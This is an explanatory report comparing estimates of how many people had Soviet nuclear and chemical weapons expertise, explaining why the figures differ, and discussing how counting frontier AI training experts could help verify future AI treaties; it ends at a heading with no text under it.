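# How many people have the expertise to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or frontier AI models

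## Why do governments try to count weapons experts?

Making a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon takes materials, equipment, money and people who know how to make it. Governments have tried to estimate how many such people exist, especially in Soviet weapons programmes. More recently, researchers have begun to ask how many people could lead the training of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. The estimates come from intelligence chiefs, auditors, former insiders and interviews. They cover different groups of people, and many rely on one person's word.

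Before it collapsed in December 1991, the Soviet Union had set up several hundred institutes to research, develop and produce weapons of mass destruction, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. After the collapse, many of the scientists there took deep pay cuts or lost their state-funded work. By early 1992, officials in Washington and other capitals feared that some would sell their knowledge to terrorists, or to Iraq, Iran or North Korea. The movement of weapons scientists, or of their knowledge, to other states or groups soon became known as "brain drain".

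Weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union faced severe hardship in the 1990s. Smithson's *Toxic Archipelago* (1999), a study of the former Soviet chemical and biological institutes, found salaries as low as $25 to $50 a month. At Arzamas and Chelyabinsk, the two main nuclear weapons laboratories, staff went without pay for two months in 1993 and held protest rallies. *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994), by the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, reported that a senior scientist with a Doctor of Sciences degree earned less than a railway conductor at the time.

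In February 1992 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, visited the Chelyabinsk laboratory and warned its scientists that "outlaw regimes and terrorists may try to exploit your situation". The laboratory's deputy director, Vladislav Nikitin, replied that nobody had left and that he knew of no job offers from abroad. He suspected that talk of defections might make matters worse (Los Angeles Times, *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*). Baker and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, nonetheless agreed within days on a science centre, which Yeltsin announced at a joint news conference (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

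This became the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Its purpose, according to an early *ISTC Fact Sheet*, was to "minimize the potential for weapons proliferation" by giving weapons specialists civilian research to do while their countries moved to a market economy. A group of scientists proposed a project, their own government approved it, and the sponsoring governments decided whether to pay for it. The grants went straight into the scientists' bank accounts. A sister centre in Kiev did the same for Ukraine.

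The plan started slowly. Physics Today (1992) reported that the United States had offered $25 million for the Moscow office and $10 million for the one in Kiev while donors were still arguing over who most deserved help. The Russian parliament put off considering the agreement until late 1993, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported in January that the plan had still created no scientific jobs. The first grants came that spring.

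Governments need a head count to work out how much money an aid programme of this kind requires. Officials at the science centres told GAO that between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists worked at the Soviet institutes when the state collapsed, not counting junior scientists and technicians. They said the grants paid senior scientists an average of $20 to $22 a day. At $20 a day and 220 working days a year, full-time pay would come to $132 million a year for 30,000 people and $330 million for 75,000. Between 1994 and March 2001, all the donors together put $328.5 million into projects at the two centres, about enough to pay 75,000 people for one year, and that sum also had to cover equipment and overheads.

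The same uncertainty made it hard to judge results. GAO counted about 9,700 senior scientists who had worked on projects the State Department had selected since 1994. That is nearly a third of the low estimate of 30,000 but only 13 per cent of the high estimate of 75,000, and the department could not say which estimate was more accurate. Many of these scientists also worked only part-time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on US-funded projects spent four and a half months or less on them. The people who supplied the range also worked for the programme, and a large number would help to justify its budget.

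Evidence of the feared brain drain is most worrying in biology. By mid-1994 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no confirmed case of Russian nuclear expertise reaching a would-be nuclear power. Russian authorities had stopped more than fifty rocket scientists at a Moscow airport in December 1992, on their way to jobs in North Korea, though the office thought the circumstances looked rather like a sting. In biology, Smithson cites a *New York Times* report that at least five Russian germ-warfare experts had gone to work in Iran for $5,000 a month, compared with $100 at home. Some experts thought such stories were exaggerated, but US officials and the director of a biological institute told her that this one was accurate. In 1998 Victor Alessi and Ronald Lehman, in the Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, credited the ISTC with keeping thousands of weapons scientists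 at home. That is difficult to test because nobody knows how many would have left without the grants.

Five people are a tiny share of any estimate of the number of Soviet weapons experts. But if the wrong five can do serious harm, a government with tens of thousands of experts also needs to know how many of them have knowledge that a foreign programme would pay for.

### Four populations

Much of the confusion about these figures comes from people using "experts" for groups of very different sizes.

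A hypothetical state's secret weapons programme employs 10,000 people, including guards, drivers, accountants and cooks as well as physicists. Together they are the *programme workforce*. The *specialists* are the 1,500 scientists and engineers who do technical work on the weapon itself. Most of them could leave without stopping the programme, because a colleague could take over or a new recruit could learn the job in a year or so. The *critical core* is the 60 specialists whom the programme could not easily replace, because they know why an early design failed or can make a process work that nobody else has got to work. Each source defines the critical core differently, and a small change in the definition can change the count several times over.

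The *minimum team* is the fewest people who together could do the job. Unlike the other three, it is not a count of people who exist. Suppose 25 people with the right mix of skills could build the weapon from scratch. A critical core of 60 might still be unable to form two such teams. If only one of the 60 understands some essential step, the core can form one team at most, and losing that person would leave it with none. A minimum team of 25 also doesn't mean that only 25 people in the world could do the work, since thousands might be able to fill most of the places on it.

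Real estimates seldom come with these labels. In January 1992 Robert Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence, gave the Senate two figures for the Soviet nuclear programme, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*. The larger, nearly a million people, is roughly a programme workforce. The smaller, one or two thousand people able to design a weapon, is closer to a critical core. The 30,000 to 75,000 "senior scientists" of the science centres are specialists, excluding the junior ones. The terms also fit an AI company fairly well. Its programme workforce includes the sales staff and lawyers, its specialists are the researchers and engineers who work on the model, and its critical core is the people it could not easily replace if a rival hired them away.

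### What the work involves

A nuclear programme depends first on people who can produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which mostly takes skill in chemical engineering, metallurgy and running large plants. Weapon designers are a different and much smaller group, with backgrounds in physics, explosives, electronics and computing. Others make the components, assemble them and interpret tests. The Soviet Union kept these tasks in separate facilities, so a person could spend a career in the weapons complex and know only one of them well.

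Chemical weapons require chemists who can make toxic compounds, engineers who can move a reaction from the laboratory to a factory, and people who test the results and design munitions. The Soviet programme also divided this work. Smithson describes a central institute that created the agents, industrial plants that produced them, separate testing grounds, and bureaus in the Moscow area that designed the delivery systems.

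A biological programme needs microbiologists (often with medical or veterinary training), engineers who can grow organisms in quantity and keep them alive, and specialists in testing and delivery. All three fields also rely on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people gain through practice and working with others and cannot get from written instructions.

Nuclear weapons experts are easier for an outsider to recognise than chemical or biological weapons experts. Smithson writes that in the early 1990s only a handful of countries had real nuclear weapons expertise, while the prevailing view was that chemical and biological weapons know-how was far more widespread, since nearly every country has chemists and microbiologists. Early aid therefore favoured nuclear scientists. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly reasoned that nuclear and missile specialists had few comparable civilian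 jobs to go to, whereas the skills of chemical and biological weapons scientists had more obvious civilian uses. This overlap with civilian work makes chemical and biological weapons experts harder to count, because an engineer who grows bacteria for a vaccine plant may or may not belong in the total.

Leading the training of a frontier AI model is a different kind of work, done mostly inside private companies. A *training run* is the large computation in which a model learns from data. Someone has to gather enormous quantities of text, code and other material for it, remove what is worthless or repeated, and decide how much of each kind to include.

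*Pre-training* is the main stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of its data, and its internal settings shift slightly each time. Developers choose the model's size and how to tune the learning process, usually by extrapolating from many small experiments, because a mistake in the full-size run can waste months of computing. *Post-training* then shapes the model's behaviour through worked examples, ratings of its answers and practice on tasks with checkable results, so that it can follow instructions or write a working program.

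All of this runs on a *computing infrastructure* of thousands of specialised chips that must work in step for weeks or months, even though individual chips fail and the connections between them become congested. Engineers divide the model among the chips, find the faults and restart the run when it breaks down. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of *FLOP*, or single arithmetic operations. For the most powerful systems of 2024 that total was about 10²⁵ (a one followed by 25 zeros), according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The leader of such an effort need not master every part but must be able to tell when one is going wrong. Probably few people get to practise this, because few organisations can pay for runs of this size.

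### Checking an AI treaty through people

Governments may one day want a treaty that limits how AI developers train or release powerful models, and counting AI experts could help them check compliance, a use that has little to do with aid. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, that states may refuse to hold back their own AI development unless they can check that others are doing the same. For example, a treaty might forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOP, and inspectors would then need a way to detect secret ones.

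Most proposals for checking an AI treaty start with the chips, which are expensive, bulky and use a lot of power. But Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of checking, and three of them rely on people who work in AI: interviews with staff, whistleblower programmes, and the ordinary work of national intelligence agencies. Checking a treaty by interviewing, registering or monitoring people with the relevant skills is called *people-based verification*. It appeals to governments because they could begin soon. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, whereas Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the chip-based methods until much more research is done.

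Inspectors would interview engineers separately about what they had worked on, for how long and with which machines, then look for answers that contradict each other or the company's records. Wasil and colleagues would combine such interviews with audits of documents and training records, and possibly reviews of code. Baker and colleagues caution that the success of this approach depends on how well the people who know the secret can lie.

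A register would be a list of the people who hold the relevant skills, declared and kept up to date by each state. Inspectors could use it to notice when people were unaccounted for. If twenty people who had led pre-training work left their companies in the same few months and turned up in no declared job, an inspector would have good reason to ask where they were. The science centres had a somewhat similar system, in which a scientist's home government had to certify his or her weapons background before any American money could flow. GAO found that the State Department had no independent means of verifying those certificates. Smithson explains that a government might inflate a scientist's credentials to win a grant, or play them down to hide a programme that it meant to keep. An AI register drawn up by the state under inspection would have the same weakness, and the state would have a stronger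 motive to misreport.

Whistleblower channels depend on a member of the secret project deciding to talk. To encourage this, Wasil and colleagues suggest legal protection, secure and anonymous ways to report, and cash rewards. They cite as a precedent the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information brings in. Because a state could prevent its engineers from contacting anyone, they also suggest regular face-to-face interviews to give each person a chance to speak. They note that a state could evade the whole scheme by keeping the organisation small.

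The chance that someone reports a secret project depends partly on the size of the minimum team. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person on the project has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is a little under 10 per cent for 10 people and above 99 per cent for 500. The independence is unrealistic, because a government would pick people it trusted and watch them closely, and Baker and colleagues take into account the loyalty of the accomplices as well as their number. Still, a treaty that relied on whistleblowers would probably work much better if a frontier run needed several hundred people than if it needed ten. For a register, the most useful figure would be the size of the critical core, since those are the people whose absence from their usual jobs an inspector would most want to notice.

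## How many people could design or build a nuclear weapon?

Estimates of the number of people with Soviet nuclear expertise range from about a thousand to a million, mostly because they cover different parts of the work.

### Gates's million and his two thousand

Both ends of that range come from Robert Gates, who told the Senate's Committee on Governmental Affairs on 15 January 1992 that nearly a million people were producing nuclear weapons and one or two thousand could design one. The Soviet Union had dissolved three weeks earlier. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, repeated his figures a month later in a paper urging the US government to put Russian scientists to work on joint projects.

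Gates's figure of nearly a million cannot be a count of scientists, because that would mean almost every scientist in the country worked on nuclear weapons. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) cites an estimate that Russia's 4,000 research institutes together employed close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991.

The staff of the weapons sites don't easily add up to a million either. Arzamas-16, one of the two design laboratories, had about 25,000 staff in the 1980s, according to the National Research Council, and the Heritage Foundation counted up to ten closed cities in the complex. Ten sites of that size would employ 250,000 people, a quarter of Gates's figure. The production plants may have been much larger than the laboratory, or Gates may have included suppliers and civilian nuclear workers. The Heritage Foundation's account gives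 no breakdown.

In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment used the same round number, "up to 1 million" employees, and added that fewer of them had either vital technical knowledge or direct access to nuclear materials. Access matters because a person can steal material without knowing any physics. The office described a reported theft of several kilograms of submarine fuel containing highly enriched uranium from a naval facility at Murmansk. The authorities reportedly recovered it in June 1994 and arrested three naval officers. Guards and storekeepers therefore belong in a count of people who pose a theft risk, though most of the million are irrelevant to concerns about brain drain.

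Gates's smaller number, the 2,000 designers, is the one that matters for brain drain. They were a small share even of the laboratories' own staff. If all of them had worked at Arzamas-16, they would have made up 8 per cent of the people there, and the real share was presumably lower because some worked at the second laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70.

The Heritage Foundation does not explain how the CIA arrived at the figure, but Gates told the senators that the agency was drawing up lists of top Soviet atomic scientists. A list of names usually gives a better estimate than an assumed share of a workforce, but it leaves out anyone the agency has never heard of, and the Soviet Union had kept these cities off its official maps. Given that secrecy, a range of one to two thousand looks narrow.

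It is also unclear what Gates meant by the skills to design a weapon. The figure of 2,000 seems high for two laboratories if he meant people who could lead a design from beginning to end, but possibly low if he meant everyone who could do some part of the calculations.

### The plutonium and uranium producers

A companion estimate was that 3,000 to 5,000 people had experience producing plutonium or enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the form of uranium that a bomb needs. The Heritage Foundation credited this number not to Gates but to Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose paper *Managing the Eastern Crisis* is dated 6 January 1992, nine days before Gates testified.

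Van Evera is the earliest named source for the figure, but he probably did not originate it. He was writing about how to prevent wars in the former Soviet empire and is unlikely to have counted enrichment engineers himself. The number may well have come from the US government, since the New York Times had run a front-page story on 1 January about a US report on the danger of Soviet nuclear skills spreading. If so, the later writers who credited it to Gates were roughly right.

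Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental and arms control group, testified to the same committee on 21 January. They thought there were "probably one or two thousand" people able to design nuclear weapons and "perhaps another 3,000-5000" with sensitive knowledge of the plants that made the material (Cochran and Paine, 1992). They gave no source for either figure. Since they spoke six days after Gates and also said "one or two thousand", their testimony does little to confirm his estimate.

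Their definition of the second group also differed from the one that the Heritage Foundation drew from Van Evera. His 3,000 to 5,000 people had experience in producing the material, while theirs had access to sensitive information on how the plants were designed and run, much of which an operator might not see in twenty years at an enrichment plant. Since the same range was given for two different groups, probably nobody had counted either of them carefully.

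Cochran and Paine needed an estimate because they were proposing a jobs programme. They added the upper ends of the two ranges to get 7,000 people, and assumed "rather arbitrarily" that each would earn $2,000 a year. Pay would come to $14 million a year, and administration, travel and consultants would bring the total to about $20 million, or 5 per cent of the $400 million Congress had already authorised for dealing with the Soviet arsenal.

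The annual cost would have depended on the definition. At $2,000 a person, it would have been $30 million for 15,000 people, $120 million for 60,000, and $2 billion for Gates's figure of one million. The assumed salary was also low. By May 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment was reporting that a scientist needed $300 to $400 a month to live on, roughly double what Cochran and Paine had allowed.

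Like the Office of Technology Assessment, they worried most about people whose skills had no civilian use, especially weapon designers. But a country trying to build its first bomb might benefit more from an enrichment engineer, even one who could find work at home making fuel for power stations, because it can't build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### Moscow's numbers and London's

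A Russian official gave higher figures at about the same time. Elhuyar's *The future of Soviet researchers*, a short item in a Basque science magazine, apparently from early 1992, quotes a man named Mikhailov, whom it calls the head of Russia's nuclear power plants. He said that more than 15,000 specialists knew how to produce plutonium and enrich uranium, and almost 3,000 knew how to make a bomb. He was probably Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister for nuclear power in Moscow. The item is weak evidence because it gets his first name wrong and does not say where he made the remark.

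Mikhailov also had a reason to give a high estimate. According to the Heritage Foundation, he wanted his ministry to have exclusive control of the $400 million from Congress and had admitted this to an American reporter. A workforce that looked more dangerous would strengthen his claim to the money. But he knew far more about the Soviet complex than anyone in Washington, so his estimate is hard to dismiss outright.

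The British government published its own estimate that November. Julian Brazier, a Conservative MP, had asked how many scientists in each former Soviet state had experience in building nuclear weapons. Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, replied that about 10,000 to 15,000 scientists had "some knowledge of nuclear weapons production" and that only 2,000 to 3,000 of them had access to the most sensitive information (Hansard, 1992). "Some knowledge" is a broader category than experience, so the larger figure probably overstates how many scientists had experience in building the weapons.

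Hamilton did not break the figures down by country, but he said that the vast majority of the scientists were Russians and that only Russia could produce nuclear weapons. A few months later James Woolsey, Gates's successor at the CIA, told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1993) that a substantial number of the scientists who had worked on weapons of mass destruction were of Ukrainian origin. The two statements can both be true, because Woolsey included chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones and was describing where people came from. Cochran and Paine, who placed almost all the nuclear designers in Russia, were describing where they lived.

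### How far the definitions explain the gaps

The table lists the main nuclear estimates in order of size. One is from the late 1990s, when a US official told Amy Smithson that the whole nuclear community numbered 50,000 to 60,000 people.

| Whom the estimate covers | Number | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone involved in producing nuclear weapons | nearly 1,000,000 | Gates, January 1992 |
| The whole nuclear community | 50,000–60,000 | A US official, to Smithson |
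| Specialists who know how to produce plutonium and enrich uranium | more than 15,000 | Mikhailov, in Elhuyar |
| Scientists with some knowledge of weapons production | 10,000–15,000 | Hamilton, in Hansard |
| People experienced in producing plutonium or enriching uranium | 3,000–5,000 | Van Evera, January 1992 |
| Specialists who know how to make a bomb | almost 3,000 | Mikhailov, in Elhuyar |
| Scientists with access to the most sensitive information | 2,000–3,000 | Hamilton, in Hansard |
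| People with the skills to design a weapon | 1,000–2,000 | Gates, January 1992 |

The three lowest figures are compatible because they cover different groups. Gates counted people able to design a weapon, Hamilton counted people with access to secrets, and Mikhailov counted people who knew how to make a bomb, which could include engineers who built warheads to other people's designs. If there were 1,500 designers, another thousand or so people might easily have seen the most sensitive information without being able to design a weapon. A reasonable rough figure for the nuclear critical core is 1,000 to 3,000, though some of these estimates may share a source.

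Hamilton's figure could also be larger than the American ones because it uses a broader definition. In the American figures, the designers and the producers of plutonium and uranium total 4,000 to 7,000 people. Hamilton's 10,000 to 15,000 would have to include another 3,000 to 11,000 scientists who knew something about other work, such as making components, assembling warheads or interpreting tests. That is plausible for a complex that built tens of thousands of warheads.

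The estimates for plutonium and uranium are harder to reconcile. The American figure is 3,000 to 5,000 and Mikhailov's is more than 15,000, for what sounds like the same group. Perhaps he counted every trained engineer at the plants and the Americans counted only those who could help another country set up a plant. But neither side said so, and judging only by the wording, they seem to disagree about the facts.

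Hamilton's two figures, 10,000 to 15,000 and 2,000 to 3,000, are also suspiciously close to Mikhailov's, more than 15,000 and almost 3,000. The British government may have got its numbers from Moscow, directly or indirectly. If it did, Hamilton's answer doesn't independently support Mikhailov's figures.

Governments also disagreed about the number of warheads, which are much easier to count than skills. Hamilton put the former Soviet arsenal at 27,000 or more, and Woolsey spoke of some 30,000. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Mikhailov, by then the minister, had put it as high as 45,000, a figure no other Russian official had confirmed. Since estimates of the warheads could differ by 50 percent, a threefold gap in estimates of the people who made the material for them is not very surprising.

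The figure of 50,000 to 60,000 is for the whole nuclear community, and it does not fit well with the figures the Moscow science centre was using for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. Glenn Schweitzer, the centre's executive director, told the National Research Council that 10,000 to 20,000 scientists, engineers and technicians formed the core of Russia's research on these weapons, and that a further 40,000 to 50,000 people had knowledge that might interest a hostile state.

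Those two groups add up to between 50,000 and 70,000 people. If 50,000 to 60,000 of them were nuclear, at most 20,000 would remain for chemical and biological weapons, and possibly none. The official who spoke to Smithson was probably counting nuclear scientists and engineers in general, including many who had never worked on a weapon. Woolsey avoided the problem in 1993 by saying only that "tens of thousands" of scientists had taken part in sensitive weapons programmes.

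### Did the nuclear experts want to leave?

In the mid-1990s the Russian newspaper *Kuranty* reported that three-quarters of aerospace and nuclear scientists would like to work abroad, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. The foundation's title, *75 Percent of Aerospace, Nuclear Scientists Want to Emigrate*, overstates the finding, because most of the scientists also said they would eventually return. The foundation did not report how many scientists answered, how they were chosen or what exactly they were asked. The figure presumably includes scientists who wanted to work abroad for only a year or two.

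If three-quarters of Gates's designers had gone abroad, 750 to 1,500 people would have left. Yet in February 1993 Woolsey said the CIA did not believe anyone had sold or transferred nuclear weapons design information to a foreign state. He thought most reports of transfers from the former Soviet Union were scams, hoaxes or exaggerations, although a few transfers of sensitive technology had occurred. The Office of Technology Assessment also had no confirmed case in mid-1994. An intelligence agency could miss one designer passing on what he remembered, but probably not hundreds.

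The laboratories' leaders were more reassuring at some times than at others. In March 1993 Vladimir Belugin, the scientific director of Arzamas-16, said that the laboratory had lost nobody, despite many proposals, particularly from the Middle East. Nikolai Yegorov, a deputy minister of atomic energy, was equally confident that nobody had sold any weapons material. In late June, after staff protested over unpaid wages, Belugin warned that it was risky to let such a place suffer, and said that Iraq had offered $2 billion for a warhead.

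Belugin gave no independent confirmation of the Iraqi offer. The Office of Technology Assessment thought he might have been trying to frighten the United States into sending more aid, but also that the general change in tone might reflect real worry in Moscow that nuclear staff were becoming easier to recruit. The office had some evidence that staff might be open to recruitment. In March 1993, two working Russian nuclear physicists told a French television programme that they saw nothing wrong with helping Iraq or Libya get the bomb.

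Official figures show that very few highly qualified people emigrated from Russia in the second half of 1992. According to a Russian statistical centre quoted by the National Research Council, 35,000 people left in that period. Only 67 of them held a candidate's degree, roughly a PhD, and only 7 held the higher doctorate. Those 74 people came from every field, and there is no reason to think that any had worked on weapons. The centre said of the much larger numbers in the press that "the origin of these data is a mystery".

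Those statistics miss people who went abroad on temporary contracts. At the Ioffe Institute, which employed 1,200 scientists, about 100 were working abroad at any time, and nobody knew how many would return. Most of the scientists in the *Kuranty* report may have had temporary work like this in mind.

Low emigration doesn't prove that the experts were loyal, because they may not have been free to leave. The Basque magazine reported that the nuclear specialists would be unable to emigrate for the next five years. Woolsey told the Senate that the emigration and customs services could monitor only the most critical personnel. If so, it mattered how many people were critical. Border officials might be able to track 2,000 designers, but 15,000 specialists would be much harder to watch, and tens of thousands would be impossible.

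Many more scientists left their institutes for other work in Russia than left the country. Several institute directors told the National Research Council that a significant number of their best people had gone into non-technical commercial jobs. The weapons laboratories shrank less than most, but Arzamas-16 still went from about 25,000 staff to 20,000. It lost more people than Gates thought could design a weapon in the entire former Soviet Union, but we can infer almost nothing about how many designers left, because the staff totals include guards and clerks as well as physicists.

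### Programmes in other countries

Woolsey told the Senate in 1993 that India and Pakistan could assemble nuclear weapons on short notice. He said Iran would probably need at least eight to ten years, or perhaps fewer with critical help from abroad. That help could include a handful of experienced foreigners.

Iraq's nuclear expertise outlasted much of its weapons programme. The government had claimed to have no nuclear weapons research sites, but United Nations inspectors then found more than twenty. Bombing in the 1991 Gulf War and nearly two years of inspections heavily damaged Iraq's weapons programmes. But Woolsey said that Iraq could start enriching uranium again because it still had the expertise, the machine tools and the drawings for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines used for enrichment.

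## How many people had chemical weapons expertise?

There are fewer estimates for chemical weapons than for nuclear weapons, and none is attributed to an intelligence chief or minister. The most detailed estimate covers a single institute, the State Institute of Organic Chemical Technology (GosNIIOKhT), which designed the Soviet Union's chemical agents and employed about 6,000 people.

### The institute that designed the agents

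Smithson got the breakdown of the 6,000 from one man, Vil Mirzayanov, who gave her a staff figure for each of the institute's four main branches. She interviewed him in Washington in April 1999. He had worked in the Soviet chemical weapons complex for 26 years, and in the early 1990s he alleged in the Russian press that it had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, the novichoks. Moscow denied it.

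| Branch | All staff | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 3,500 | 500–600 |
| Shikhany | about 1,500 | about 600 |
| Volgograd | 500–700 | no separate figure |
| Novocheboksarsk | about 300 | no separate figure |
| Four branches together | 5,800–6,000 | at least 1,100–1,200 |

Shikhany's 1,500 staff probably include its 600 scientists. Smithson's wording is slightly ambiguous, but the branch figures add up to the 6,000 total only if the scientists are included. Counting them separately would give 6,400 to 6,600.

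Most of the institute's staff were not scientists. Scientists made up about one in six or seven employees in Moscow and two in five at Shikhany, where the work included making and testing agents. If their share at the Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk branches was between these figures, the whole institute had roughly 1,200 to 1,600 scientists. It cannot have had more than 2,200, even if every employee at those two branches was a scientist.

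Mirzayanov was recalling these numbers years after the Soviet collapse, and Smithson cites nobody else for the three smaller branches. The Moscow figure has some support, since her table of job cuts, compiled from interviews in Moscow that September, also lists 3,500 staff there in 1990 (the branch was down to 1,500 by the time of the interviews). His estimate of 500 to 600 scientists there also looks about right against the grant records, which show that some 650 scientists had worked on the branch's twelve ISTC projects by 1999, though some of them came from other chemical institutes.

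### Plants, test sites and the army

GosNIIOKhT invented and tested the agents, but it did not make them in bulk or put them into weapons. Nerve agents came from the Khimprom factories at Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk, and blister agents from Dzerzhinsk. There were testing sites at Shikhany and at Nukus in Uzbekistan. The bureaus that designed the munitions belonged to a different ministry, which Mirzayanov thought might have been the Ministry of Defence.

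The 6,000 does not include specialists who worked for the army or the health ministry. Shalkovskyi (2002), in *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, describes a Military Academy of Chemical Protection in Moscow that trained specialists and helped to develop nerve agents from 1943, and a separate military research institute at Shikhany. He also describes a closed branch of the health ministry whose institutes looked after plant workers and collected data on the agents' toxicity. A toxicologist there might have known a good deal that would interest a foreign programme.

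Shalkovskyi, a Ukrainian diplomat, gave a figure of about 30,000 for the whole chemical programme in his master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, crediting it to the American weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker. In the introduction he writes 30,000 people, but two chapters later he writes 30,000 scientists. The first is far more believable, since the institute at the centre of the programme had fewer than 2,200 scientists.

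Tucker and Vogel (2000) are vaguer about the size of the Soviet effort in *Preventing the Proliferation of Chemical and Biological Weapon Materials and Know-How*. They write that the chemical and biological programmes together employed "tens of thousands of scientists and technicians", and that the biological programme was larger, with roughly 65,000 employees of all kinds. These figures are consistent with a chemical workforce of 15,000, 30,000 or 50,000.

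Russia declared 24 former chemical weapons production facilities under the 1993 treaty banning such weapons. If the programme did employ 30,000 people, 6,000 of them at GosNIIOKhT, the other 24,000 would average 1,000 per facility, or fewer after subtracting staff in the army, design bureaus and test sites. That is a plausible size for a factory. But the weapons units were typically inside large chemical complexes, some of which also made commercial products, so the headcount depends on whether one includes the whole complex or only the workshops that made the agent.

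### The 3,500 critical scientists

Smithson also reports an estimate of 3,500 chemical weapons scientists "of high-risk proliferation concern", which is meant to cover the critical core of the whole Soviet programme. GosNIIOKhT's Moscow branch coincidentally had the same number of staff, but that figure includes every technician and clerk in one building complex.

The second 3,500 was the US government's number. Officials Smithson interviewed in May and October 1999 called it a working estimate of the people with critical knowledge, and said the total number of chemical weapons scientists was much higher. She does not report how they arrived at it. An official told her that the 2,000 nuclear scientists on the government's critical list either knew every aspect of a weapon system or had deep skills in a speciality such as design or fabrication. She gives no such criteria for the chemists,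 so readers can't tell whether "critical" meant someone who could devise a new agent, someone who could run a plant, or both.

The estimate implies that much of the critical knowledge lay outside GosNIIOKhT. Even if the institute had as many as 2,200 scientists and officials counted all of them as critical, another 1,300 people would have to have worked elsewhere. With the more likely figure of 1,200 to 1,600 scientists, that number would be around 2,000. The munitions designers are the obvious candidates. Smithson argues that a country seeking chemical weapons would find it harder to disperse an agent effectively than to obtain the recipe, which would make these designers some of the most valuable people in the weapons programme. Yet the people running the grant programmes had no contact with them and apparently did not know which institutes they worked in.

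One US official told Smithson that the number of chemical scientists to target was "one of the hardest things to estimate". There was still no definitive list of them in the late 1990s. The ISTC had identified the ten chemical sites it considered most worrying and was working with about five, but a host government could reject an institute's application before the ISTC saw it. If Moscow wanted to keep an institute secret, the ISTC could not find out that the institute had done weapons work.

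US officials knew the Soviet nuclear scientists much better than the chemists. American and Soviet officials had been negotiating over nuclear arms since the late 1960s, and scientists from the two countries ran joint experiments on monitoring treaties in the 1980s. These contacts helped steer grants to nuclear scientists. In 1995 more than 63 per cent of the scientists on ISTC grants were nuclear weapons experts and only 3 per cent were chemical weapons experts, although the US government estimated that there were more critical chemists than critical nuclear scientists. Chemists also sent in few proposals, which contributed to the gap.

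Smithson used the government's estimate of 3,500 critical chemists to calculate the cost of adequate support. The World Bank put the Russian poverty line in 1999 at about $37 a month per person, so keeping 3,500 four-person households above it would take $6.2 million a year. The four main grant programmes had been spending about $1.9 million a year on chemists, and she recommended at least tripling that. She thought the government's estimate was conservative, so she presumably considered $6.2 million too low as well. If there were 7,000 critical chemists, the cost would be $12.4 million a year.

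Few if any of the chemists seem to have gone to work for foreign weapons programmes. Smithson wrote at the end of 1999 that there was no indication that any had "gone astray", though she found credible reports that biologists had. Tucker and Vogel are less sure. They cite reports that three Russians who had worked on the novichoks took part in a Syrian research centre. The centre was set up under a 1992 agreement between the Russian and Syrian governments, and its work included defence against chemical weapons. Shalkovskyi concluded that Iran and Syria had hired some Russian chemical and biological experts, but that the brain drain was very limited.

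An ISTC official estimated that 95 per cent of the people at GosNIIOKhT wanted nothing more to do with poison gas, though the official worked for the programme that was supposed to produce this result. Even if the estimate is right, 5 per cent of the 1,500 people left in Moscow would be 75 people who had not ruled it out, many more than the three in the Syrian reports.

### Why there is no firm upper limit

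Many more people could have helped to make a chemical weapon than worked on one. A senior ISTC official told Smithson that this problem, unlike the nuclear one, had "no sharp borders", because almost every chemical and biological institute in the Soviet Union had done at least a little defence work. Some got only 2 per cent of their money from the Ministry of Defence. A chemist at such an institute might have spent one month in fifty on a military contract, perhaps without knowing what it was for. There is no natural cutoff between him, whom it seems wrong to count as a weapons expert, and a colleague who spent half his career on the same contracts, whom it seems wrong to leave out.

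Civilian industry makes it even harder to say who had chemical weapons expertise. Chemists who develop pesticides share much of their training with those who develop nerve agents, and the two industries use similar equipment. Mirzayanov said that the Soviet Union based the novichoks on farm chemicals to hide their production inside a legitimate industry. In 1997 the American company DuPont announced a joint venture to make herbicides with the Khimprom factory at Novocheboksarsk, which had produced nerve agents. Some of the same engineers may have worked on both herbicides and nerve agents.

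Governments did not always know where the weapons work had been done. According to Tucker and Vogel, Kazakhstan learned only around the late 1990s that a chemical plant at Pavlodar had an abandoned chemical weapons facility on its site. Before then, it probably had no list of the people who had worked there.

The US government's figure of 3,500 excludes civilian chemists. The National Research Council's figure of close to a million scientists and engineers includes them, but it is far too broad because it covers every other field as well. Counting only qualified chemists would still not be very useful, because most have never worked with anything as dangerous as a nerve agent, and a degree does not show whether someone could handle one safely or make more than a trace of it. But a ceiling that left out all civilians would be too low, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in the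 1990s with chemists who had never belonged to a state programme.

### Iraq's pesticide company

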